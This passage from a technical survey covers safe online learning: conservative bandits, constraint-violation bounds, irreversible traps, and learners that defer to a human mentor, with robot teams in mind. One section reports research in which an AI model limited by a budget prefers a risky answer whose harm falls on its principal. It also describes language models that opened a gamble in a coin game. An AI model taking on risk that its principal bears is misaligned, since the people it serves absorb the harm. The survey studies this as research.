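On harder problems, the ratio rises to order $\log T$. Immorlica and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves this order and proved that none can do better. When $T$ is 10,000, its natural logarithm is about 9, so the guarantee may cover only a small fraction of the comparator's reward. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) proves that a constant ratio is possible when budgets grow at least in proportion to time. In *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity* (2023), a single algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on random inputs and earns a fraction of the best achievable reward on adversarial ones. It never exceeds its budget in either case, even if an adversary keeps the reward too low for the mission to succeed.

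### Conservative bandits

A baseline floor suits operators who already have an acceptable policy and worry about what a learner might do while trying to improve it. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point while it tests new web pages. If the baseline action earns $\mu_0$ per round on average, the learner's expected total reward after every round $t$ must be at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction it may lose.

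The learner meets this rule by building up a surplus of reward before it explores. Take $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, so that the floor rises by 0.45 per round. Each use of the baseline adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untested action might earn nothing and reduce the surplus by 0.45, so the learner must use the baseline nine times before its first experiment. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the action with the best optimistic estimate, much as LinUCB does, and then checks the surplus using pessimistic estimates. If the action might bring total reward below the floor, the learner uses the baseline instead. As it gathers data, the pessimistic estimates rise and experiments require less surplus.

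A simpler method, BudgetFirst, uses only the baseline until it has built up enough budget for the whole mission. Wu and colleagues showed that this multiplies regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, whereas Conservative UCB adds a term of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ for $K$ alternatives. For 10 alternatives and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, an unrestricted learner's bound is 316. BudgetFirst raises it to about 6,300 and Conservative UCB to 516. Wu and colleagues also proved that added regret of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is unavoidable. Against an adversary, their method adds $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, or 4,000 in this example, and they left open whether that much is necessary.

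The algorithms were tested in simulation, with results averaged over about 4,000 runs per setting. The baseline earned 0.5, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of an unrestricted learner. Unbalanced MOSS, a rival algorithm that has to meet the floor only at the end, had lower regret because it explored early. But it also broke the floor in the early rounds, when an operator is least likely to tolerate losses.

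A floor on reward limits harm only to the extent that the reward counts that harm. Suppose a sortie earns 1 if it does no damage and 0 otherwise, and the baseline does damage on 2% of sorties. If $\alpha$ is only 1%, the floor is 99% of 98%, or 97.02%, so the team may do damage on 2.98% of sorties. Over 10,000 sorties, that allows 298 damaging sorties instead of 200, an increase of almost half.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to learners that use context, so the baseline could be a rule that picks a route based on the weather. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the rewards the learner receives instead of their expected values, which is closer to what an operator would see. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions affect later situations, an experiment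 may leave the machine in a state from which even the baseline policy performs badly. Returning to the baseline then no longer restores the surplus.

### Limits in every round

Because the floor applies to a running total, a learner with a long safe record can take many bad actions in a row without falling below it. In the example above, after 1,000 uses of the baseline, the learner's total is 50 above the floor, so it could earn no reward for the next 111 rounds. A stage-wise constraint prevents this by requiring the expected reward of every action to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's.

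No learner can meet this requirement from the first round unless it already knows a safe action. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) assumes that a baseline policy supplies one and explores by changing it slightly. The learner forms a mixture of the baseline action $x_b$ and a random direction $\zeta$:

$$(1-\rho)\,x_b + \rho\,\zeta$$

Let $r_b$ be the baseline's expected reward, and suppose the random part's expected reward is at least $-S$. The mixture's expected reward is then at least $(1-\rho)r_b - \rho S$, which is at or above the floor as long as $\rho \le \alpha r_b/(S+r_b)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $r_b = 0.5$ and $S = 1$, the random part can make up at most 3.3% of the mixture. The learner uses these mixtures until it has enough data to identify a wider set of safe actions.

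The method requires actions that can change by small amounts, such as speed or height. It also relies heavily on the linear model, because the learner uses small changes near the baseline to judge actions far from it. For example, tests at slightly higher speeds may not reveal that a vehicle skids once it goes a third faster. The constraint covers only expected reward, so an unlucky outcome can still fall below the floor.

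Recent papers, including *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), still assume that the learner knows the baseline's reward. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of agents chooses a common action, and the floor applies to the average of their expected rewards. This protects the network as a whole, but an action that serves most agents well can meet the floor even if it is very bad for one of them.

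### Regret and constraint violation together

In many problems, no safe action is known, and the limit itself may vary. A weaker rule then lets the learner break the limit for a while, as long as its total violation grows slowly. Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau (2015), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Long-term Constraints*, describe limits that must hold in total over the whole run but not in each round. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected that careful rounds can then cancel out dangerous ones. Suppose the limit is 0.5 units of harm per round, and a team does no harm in 5,000 rounds and 1 unit in each of 5,000 others. Its total excess is zero, but recent work usually counts only the excess from rounds above the limit, which gives a violation of 2,500 units.

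In 2009 Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved that regret and violation cannot both be sublinear in general if conditions vary arbitrarily and the comparator has to meet the limit only on average. Suppose a team may do 5,000 units of harm over 10,000 sorties. In the first half, the fast route earns 1 and does 1 unit of harm per sortie, while the slow route earns nothing and does no harm. In the second half neither route earns anything, and either both are harmless or both do 1 unit of harm per sortie. If the second half is harmless, a comparator that always flies fast earns 5,000 within the limit. If it is harmful, a comparator that always flies slow meets the limit exactly. The team has to choose its routes in the first half without knowing which case will follow. If it flies fast on 2,500 of those 5,000 sorties, it will either earn 2,500 less than the comparator or exceed the limit by 2,500.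 Any other split makes one of these figures larger.

Later algorithms avoid this result by using a weaker comparator, which must meet the limit in every round. According to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025), researchers adopted this comparator because of the negative result. The algorithms also assume that at least one action meets the limit in every round. With a limit of 0.5 per sortie, this assumption excludes the harmful second half, because neither route meets the limit there. In the remaining case, the comparator can no longer always fly fast, but it can do so on a random half of its sorties, with an expected harm of 0.5 each, and earn 2,500. The team can do the same. The impossibility result still stands, and anyone who applies the newer theorems needs evidence that some fixed action would be acceptable throughout the mission.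 Low regret against that action means very little if the only acceptable choice is to stay parked.

Under this assumption, *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) was the first paper to achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ without further restrictive conditions. The learner picks numerical settings, such as a speed and a height. The losses and limits must be convex, meaning that a setting halfway between two others is never worse than the average of the two. After each round, the learner multiplies the violation by a weight that grows exponentially with the total violation so far, and adds the result to the loss. It then adjusts its settings in the direction that reduces this sum.

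In suitably scaled units, with total violation $Q_T$ and regret $R_T$, the proof arrives at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\lambda Q_T} + R_T \;\le\; \sqrt{T} + 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

The exponential is positive, so regret is at most $\sqrt{T}+1$. Regret is also at least $-T/2$ in these units, so the exponential is at most a little more than $T$. That limits $Q_T$ to roughly $2\sqrt{T}\ln T$. The rising weight acts like the rising prices in the knapsack problem, because it eventually outweighs any steady mission gain.

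The constants matter in practice. If a single round can exceed the limit by at most 1, the bounds over 10,000 rounds are 202 for regret and 4,239 for violation. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier*, obtained a far smaller violation bound for problems with two settings.

| Rounds | Violation bound, Sinha and Vaze | Violation bound for two settings, Balasundaram and colleagues |
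|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,239 (0.42 per round) | 86 (0.009) |
| 1,000,000 | 60,807 (0.061) | 400 (0.0004) |
| 100,000,000 | 792,000 (0.0079) | 1,857 (0.00002) |

The improvement comes from a geometric argument about an algorithm that Vaze and Sinha had already published. The learner stores every limit it has seen and moves to the nearest settings that would have satisfied all of them. Each violation shows that some settings it had counted as safe are not, and removing them shrinks either the area or the perimeter of the safe region. Both are finite, so the total violation stays small. Balasundaram and colleagues note that the best known lower bound on violation depends on the number of settings and does not grow with time, although researchers had widely believed that $\sqrt{T}$ violation was unavoidable at $\sqrt{T}$ regret.

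An operator who cares more about the limit than the mission can also accept more regret in exchange for less violation. Sinha and Vaze (2025) proved in *Beyond $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* that regret of order $T^{\beta}$ is achievable with violation of order $T^{1-\beta}$ over $T$ rounds, where the designer picks $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1. With $\beta = 3/4$ and 10,000 rounds, regret is 1,000 and violation is 10, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of settings. The general version of their method takes about $T^d$ steps of computation per round for $d$ settings. That is 100 million steps for two settings, and far too many for a small drone with several settings.

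All of these algorithms need more feedback than a machine in the field usually gets. After each round, the learner must know at least how its loss and its violation would have changed with slightly different settings, and the geometric method needs the whole limit. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) reports that no one has yet proved bounds that control regret and violation together with high probability when limits vary at random. If an operator knows only that violation averages 100 over many runs, they can be 99% confident only that violation in a single run will stay below 10,000.

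### Agents that must survive on a budget

A budget can also distort an agent's choices after it has finished learning. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analysed an agent that adds each reward to its budget and subtracts each loss. The process stops when the budget reaches zero. The agent knows all the probabilities and maximizes its expected total reward, so it has no built-in preference for or against risk.

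The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's patience. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The table shows the assistant's three options, first without a budget and then with a budget of 10 and one round left.

| Reply | Possible outcomes | Expected reward | Expected reward, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
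| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

An agent with a budget of 10 cannot lose more than 10, so it loses the same amount in both bad outcomes. The extreme answer then looks best because it fails least often. When many rounds remain, the same low budget makes the agent cautious, because stopping early would forfeit all later rewards. In this example, the agent switches away from the extreme answer at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer, which has the highest expected reward.

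The principal, the person or organization that the agent works for, may have to bear the whole loss of 100. The extreme answer is then worth 4.5 to the principal, less than the moderate answer's 7. Raising the penalty does not help. If the worst outcome counted as −1,000, the extreme answer would be worth −40.5 to the principal, but the agent would still value it at 9. Instead, the principal has to reward a safe outcome that the harmful action cannot produce. Only the request for more detail leads to a neutral user, so in this last round a bonus of more than 8 for that outcome would change the agent's choice. If every action can lead to the harmful outcome, Jarne Ornia and colleagues cannot guarantee that any bonus will work. The interests of agent and principal also diverge when the agent plans over fewer rounds than the principal cares about, because a short horizon makes risky actions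 more attractive.

The same problem can affect a team with a harm allowance. If one action can do 100 units of harm when only 10 remain, stopping the team afterwards does not cap the harm. A team that maximizes mission reward until it is stopped also has no reason to treat that action as worse than one that does 10 units, because either would use up the allowance. The knapsack model avoids this problem by assuming that one round uses at most 1 unit.

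Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent. They also gave five language models a small version of the problem. A player starts with $1 and repeatedly chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Over three rounds, opening with gold gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for opening with silver, because a bankrupt player owes nothing. Given time to reason, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all opened with gold. They chose silver when the game lasted ten rounds or when they were told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, chose silver in both games. The trial was a qualitative illustration with no statistical analysis, so it cannot show how often such models would gamble.

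## Proofs for mistakes that cannot be undone

All the learners discussed so far can continue after a bad round. But if a vehicle drives into a crowd, driving well afterwards does not undo the harm, and a drone that destroys itself cannot act again. Theorists use the term "trap" for a state from which no later action can recover the lost value.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell them apart before it acts.

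Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round, Hell gives 0, and the mission lasts 10,000 rounds. A learner that chooses by a coin flip has an expected regret of 5,000. If it chooses one action with probability 0.7, its expected regret is 7,000 in the world where that action leads to Hell. Any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds in at least one of the two worlds. EXP3 would find the better action by trying both, but here a single wrong trial leaves the learner in Hell for the rest of the mission. Avoiding every untried action doesn't help, since one of them may lead to Heaven.

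Most theorists avoid this problem. Some reset the learner to its starting state at intervals, which is possible in a simulator. Others assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can repair every mistake. Many judge the learner only from its present state onward. All actions in Hell earn the same, so by this standard everything a learner does there is optimal. Kosoy points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

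### Agents that explore until they come to harm

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a broad result of this kind. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. In some of those environments, a large reward comes only after a sequence of actions that the agent has rarely tried, so to do well in all of them, the agent has to keep trying everything forever.

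If a sequence of actions has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, trying it 500 times will destroy the agent with a probability of 99.3%. Unlimited attempts make destruction certain. Under the theorem, the only alternative is that the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a machine in the real world that cannot reach a dangerous state has lost much of its ability to act. They assume that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

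The theorem does not specify when the harm will occur, so it cannot be used to predict the outcome of a mission of 10,000 rounds. It covers only agents that aim to do well in every computable environment, and no exploration schedule is safe for those agents. To avoid traps, a machine needs some knowledge that it did not get by trial, such as a list of known safe actions or answers from a mentor it can ask for the right action.

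### Delegating to a mentor

Kosoy derived a regret bound for a learner with a mentor (the paper calls it an "advisor") in an environment with traps and no resets. The learner has one extra action, which is to delegate. The mentor then acts on its behalf, and the learner observes the mentor's action and the resulting state.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The learner gives them equal probability at first and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round.

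The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take a best long-term action with a probability greater than some number $\epsilon$. Even a very poor mentor can meet these conditions. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the mentor can waste almost 95% of its actions, as long as none of them leads into a trap.

The learner works in intervals of fixed length. At the start of each interval, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it delegates to the mentor if any hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the mentor would never take that action in that situation. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. If it discards the one it is following, it takes only actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis, and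 delegates when there are none.

The check works because the mentor never enters traps, so any action it might take is safe. The learner delegates when its hypotheses differ about what the mentor would do, and the mentor's choice is evidence of which one is true. With $N$ hypotheses, the initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, and the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$. Some danger remains because the learner may discard the true hypothesis and act on a false one.

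Kosoy discounts later rewards, so only about the next $H$ rounds matter. Regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $H^{1/4}$. For 10,000 rounds, these expressions are 1,000 and 10, but they leave out factors that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and repairable mistakes that each lose about one round's reward, the factor for regret is about 98, even with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1. The bound therefore exceeds the largest possible regret until $H$ passes about 92 million. Ten hypotheses would be very few for a vehicle in unfamiliar terrain, and the proof fails if none of them is true.

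### Why a low average risk is not enough

When a single catastrophe ends the mission, a low average risk per round can still mean a high total risk. If a drone has a 0.0001 risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds, its chance of getting through all of them safely is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%.

The $\sqrt{T}$ bounds of ordinary online learning are far too weak for mistakes that cannot be undone. Over 10,000 rounds, a regret of 100 against a perfectly safe comparator allows an average risk of 1% per round, which makes the chance of surviving every round practically zero. Holding the total chance of catastrophe to 1% requires a risk per round of about one in a million, or about one in 100 million if the mission lasts a million rounds.

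Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built this requirement into the objective. In each round the learner observes an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ measurements that describe its situation, and then either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ of an action $y_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, regret is

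$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) \; - \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the learner survives with probability 0.95, the learner's regret is 0.04. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice a machine can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

The aim is subconstant regret, meaning that total regret, and not only the average, goes to zero as $T$ grows. Although risk can only accumulate during a mission, the total can shrink with $T$ because $T$ is the mission's planned length, and the designer tunes the algorithm to it. A learner set up for a million rounds is more careful from the first round than one set up for 10,000. A team that operates longer than planned loses the guarantee.

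### When few questions mean near-certain catastrophe

A mentor's answers are useful only if they carry over to other situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one it would choose now:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

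Suppose the mentor approved take-off in a wind of 8 metres per second and the wind is now 8.5. If $L$ is 0.002 per metre per second, reusing that answer adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

Even with this assumption, in the general case the worst-case regret of any algorithm approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This means that, in the worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

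In the proof, the situation in each round is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. Plaut and colleagues divide this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, while the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section. An answer about one section gives no information about the others.

With 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It guesses wrong in about half of them and so takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. If the learner asks more questions, an adversary can use more sections, as long as there are still far fewer sections than rounds.

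### An algorithm that asks in unfamiliar situations

That construction needs a mentor whose policy can flip arbitrarily from one section to the next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, which for two actions is the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. The class of rules "fly if the wind is below some limit" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule allows flying in the stronger of two winds but not in the weaker.

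A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are smooth, meaning that any set of situations has at most a fixed multiple of its probability under a uniform draw. If an adversary can pick exact inputs, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The Littlestone dimension is infinite even for the wind rules.

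The algorithm for two actions runs as follows:

1. Replace the class of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and give each policy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, with a small probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer, as Hedge does. Then select a policy that fits the answer.
3. In every other round, draw a policy with probability proportional to its weight.
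4. Among the stored situations in which the mentor took the action that the selected policy now proposes, find the nearest. If it is further away than a threshold distance, ask the mentor, copy its action, and store the situation with the answer.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The random questions limit how many wrong actions the learner takes, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds, because the learner acts alone only when the mentor has made the same choice in a nearby situation. For a million rounds and one measurement, the learner asks at random in 10% of rounds and uses a threshold distance of 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 100 wrong actions, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total regret is about 0.01.

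In general, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithms, so both regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero as $T$ grows. The same regret bound holds if the learner adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, which suits harm that accumulates without ending the mission. No bandit learner can achieve this in every environment. The mentor makes it possible by revealing which actions are bad before the learner takes them.

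The omitted factors are large enough to matter. The regret bound includes $\ln T$, which is 13.8 for a million rounds and raises the figure of 0.01 to 0.14. With ten measurements, it raises the bound from 0.52 to 7.2. Regret cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 7.2 guarantees nothing, and even if every other factor is 1, the bound does not fall below 1 until about $10^{42}$ rounds. Computation is another obstacle because the learner has to update weights on a list of policies. In the example with one measurement, a class with a VC dimension of 3 may need a list of about $7 \times 10^{16}$ policies.

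### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A team with a mission also has to earn reward, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a learner could do this in an environment with traps while asking fewer and fewer questions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that it can, under similar assumptions. Their proof covers Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process may contain traps and infinitely many states, and nobody resets the learner.

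Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is $T-1$. As with policy regret, the comparator's rewards reflect the consequences of its own actions.

The proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The figures below are for a million steps, one measurement and $L = 1$, and they ignore constants and logarithms.

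1. *From constant answers to occasional answers.* The proof begins with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step and makes very few wrong predictions. The new learner asks in a random sample of about 32,000 steps and learns only from those. This multiplies the number of wrong predictions by at most the ratio of steps to questions, which is about 32.
2. *From wrong predictions to catastrophe.* The learner now also asks whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.001 away. Each wrong action then adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 0.032.
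3. *From catastrophe to reward.* The learner stays the same. A wrong action can lead it away from the states the mentor would have reached, which may cost up to 1 unit of reward in each remaining step. Regret in reward is therefore at most about a million times 0.032, or 32,000 in all.

The last reduction works because the learner never uses the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including those that measure how far the learner's states drift from the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues caution that avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment does not ensure high reward there.

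Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret and the number of questions over $T$ steps are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for states with $n$ measurements. The average of each per step is therefore of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$.

| Measurements | Regret per step, and share of steps with a question, over 1,000,000 steps | Steps needed to bring both down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1,000,000 |
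| 5 | 0.32 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 0.53 | $10^{22}$ |

A machine that describes its situation with ten measurements may have to ask for help in more than half of its first million steps. It needs a stored answer near every situation it might meet, and the number of answers needed grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Irreversible mistakes may not be the main reason it asks so often. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it assumes that every mistake is recoverable.

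Earlier proofs for processes with traps, including Kosoy's, covered only finitely many states, and a learner with enough time can ask about each one. However, Kosoy's learner can outperform a mediocre mentor, while this theorem guarantees only that the learner approaches the mentor's level. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded answers could greatly reduce the number of questions.

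### Pessimism as an alternative

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the measure of similarity with worst-case reasoning. Their agent assigns probabilities to a possibly infinite list of models of the world. At each step it keeps the most probable models, taking just enough for their combined probability to exceed $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

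Suppose the agent has three models with probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. A familiar route is worth 0.6 under all of them, and an untried shortcut is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The shortcut is worth about 0.86 on average, so an ordinary learner would take it. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent keeps the two most probable models, and the shortcut is worth at least 0.8 under both, so the agent takes it. With $\beta = 0.97$, the agent also keeps the third model, under which the shortcut is worth 0, so it stays on the familiar route. LinUCB would take the shortcut, since it gives a bonus to uncertain actions.

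An agent this cautious rarely tries anything new, so the mentor explores instead. At each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

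Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Suppose no vehicle in the team has ever driven onto a playground. With a suitable set of models and a large enough $\beta$, the agent will almost certainly never cause this unless the mentor has done so first. The designers do not have to describe the event to the machine, so the result is relevant to DARPA's worry that commanders cannot anticipate every safeguard.

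The protection against an event ends once the event has a precedent, so it no longer covers driving onto a playground if the mentor has done so once. The performance results are limits without rates of convergence, so they give no figure for 10,000 rounds. They also measure the agent's performance from its current position, like the standard that counts an agent in Hell as optimal, so only the theorem about precedents covers traps. Cohen and Hutter accept that the calculations are intractable in general, and they cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

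Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed another agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible outcomes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

### What the proofs require of the mentor

In all these proofs, the mentor answers before the learner has to act. A drone out of radio contact cannot reach a mentor, and DARPA wanted CREATE teams to keep working without central communication. Even with a perfect link, a person would need nearly 1,700 hours to answer the 100,000 questions in the million-round example at one minute each.

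The mentor also has to be safe, because the theorems of Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, it has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds, and so does a learner with zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

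Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor might never happen to take a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, yet might not recognize that sequence while a machine carries it out. A proof about a mentor who chooses the action therefore doesn't apply to a supervisor who only watches and intervenes.

Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy from a class the learner knows. Two operators who would answer the same question differently violate this assumption, as does one operator who becomes more cautious after an accident. Kosoy's mentor may act at random but must never take an action that leads into a trap. A mentor who does so even once in 10,000 times breaks this condition, because the learner treats every action the mentor might take as safe.

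### Similarity in new situations

Local generalization is a strong assumption because cases that look alike can carry very different risks. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a description based on size treats two very different cases as close. A drone has the same problem if two fields look alike to its camera but only one has people in it, hidden under trees. The drone could then kill someone by reusing the stored answer from a very similar image.

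The learner needs an exact distance to the nearest relevant answer, but it does not need to know $L$ or to build the description itself. Plaut and colleagues compare having this distance to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. The proofs also depend on the assumption. If every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the learner must avoid every mistake, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell showed that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

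Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in practice in CoinRun, a video game where agents can learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. The researchers compared several methods for deciding when such an agent should ask a supervisor for help. Can asking for help mitigate the problem? According to *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where some of them work, the answer is "mostly yes", but current methods have "substantial weaknesses". A game with a readily available supervisor is a mild test, so those weaknesses are a reason not to assume that a machine in the field will recognise a new situation.

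### Learners without a mentor

A learner without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that in each round either follows a baseline policy or abstains. The baseline works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere. If every input is far from anything familiar, sublinear regret is impossible, because the learner cannot safely find out where the baseline helps. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, Plaut's algorithm achieves sublinear expected regret by learning only where it can guarantee that an error will not be catastrophic.

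This result assumes that abstaining is harmless. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but a drone in flight cannot simply do nothing. DARPA's "unexpected missions" may also fall under the impossibility result, since every input could be far from the machine's experience.

### Several learners with one mentor

Each of these theorems covers one learner and one mentor, so applying them to a team with a single mentor requires further assumptions. If 20 machines each ask independently in 3.2% of steps, two or more will ask at the same time in about 13% of steps. A mentor who can answer only one question per step leaves the others to act without advice, which the proofs do not allow. A team also faces a higher risk of catastrophe than a single machine. If each of the 20 machines independently has a 1% chance of catastrophe over the mission, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%.

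A designer could instead treat the whole team as one learner, which would also cover cases where one machine's action endangers another. But the state would then have to include every machine's measurements. With 20 machines and one measurement each, $n$ is 20, and the average-regret factor after a million steps is 0.72. The machines would also need to share their observations at every step, which again requires reliable communication.

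## Proofs and simulations for teams of robots

Treating a whole team as one learner soon becomes impractical, so most designs give each robot its own learner. The team can still do badly even if every learner has low regret.

### Individual regret and team regret

Suppose two robots choose between plans A and B in each of 10,000 rounds. The team earns 1 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If both always choose A, the team earns 10,000. Neither robot has any individual regret, because the team would have earned nothing if only one robot had switched to B. Team regret, measured against the best joint plan of both always choosing B, is 90,000.

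The robots do not learn from experience to leave this position. If each tries B at random in 1% of rounds, both try it together about once in 10,000 rounds. A robot that tries B nearly always finds its partner on A, so it earns 0.1 per round on average from B, against 0.99 from A. A learner such as EXP3 will therefore choose A even more often.

When every member has low regret, the team approaches what game theorists call a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a set of frequencies for the joint actions such that no member would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. In the example, if a robot's partner chooses A in a share $p$ of rounds, always choosing A would earn $p$ per round and always choosing B would earn $10(1-p)$. The larger of these is never below 10/11, or about 0.91, so no-regret learning guarantees the team only 9% of what plan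 B would earn.

### Shared observations and collisions

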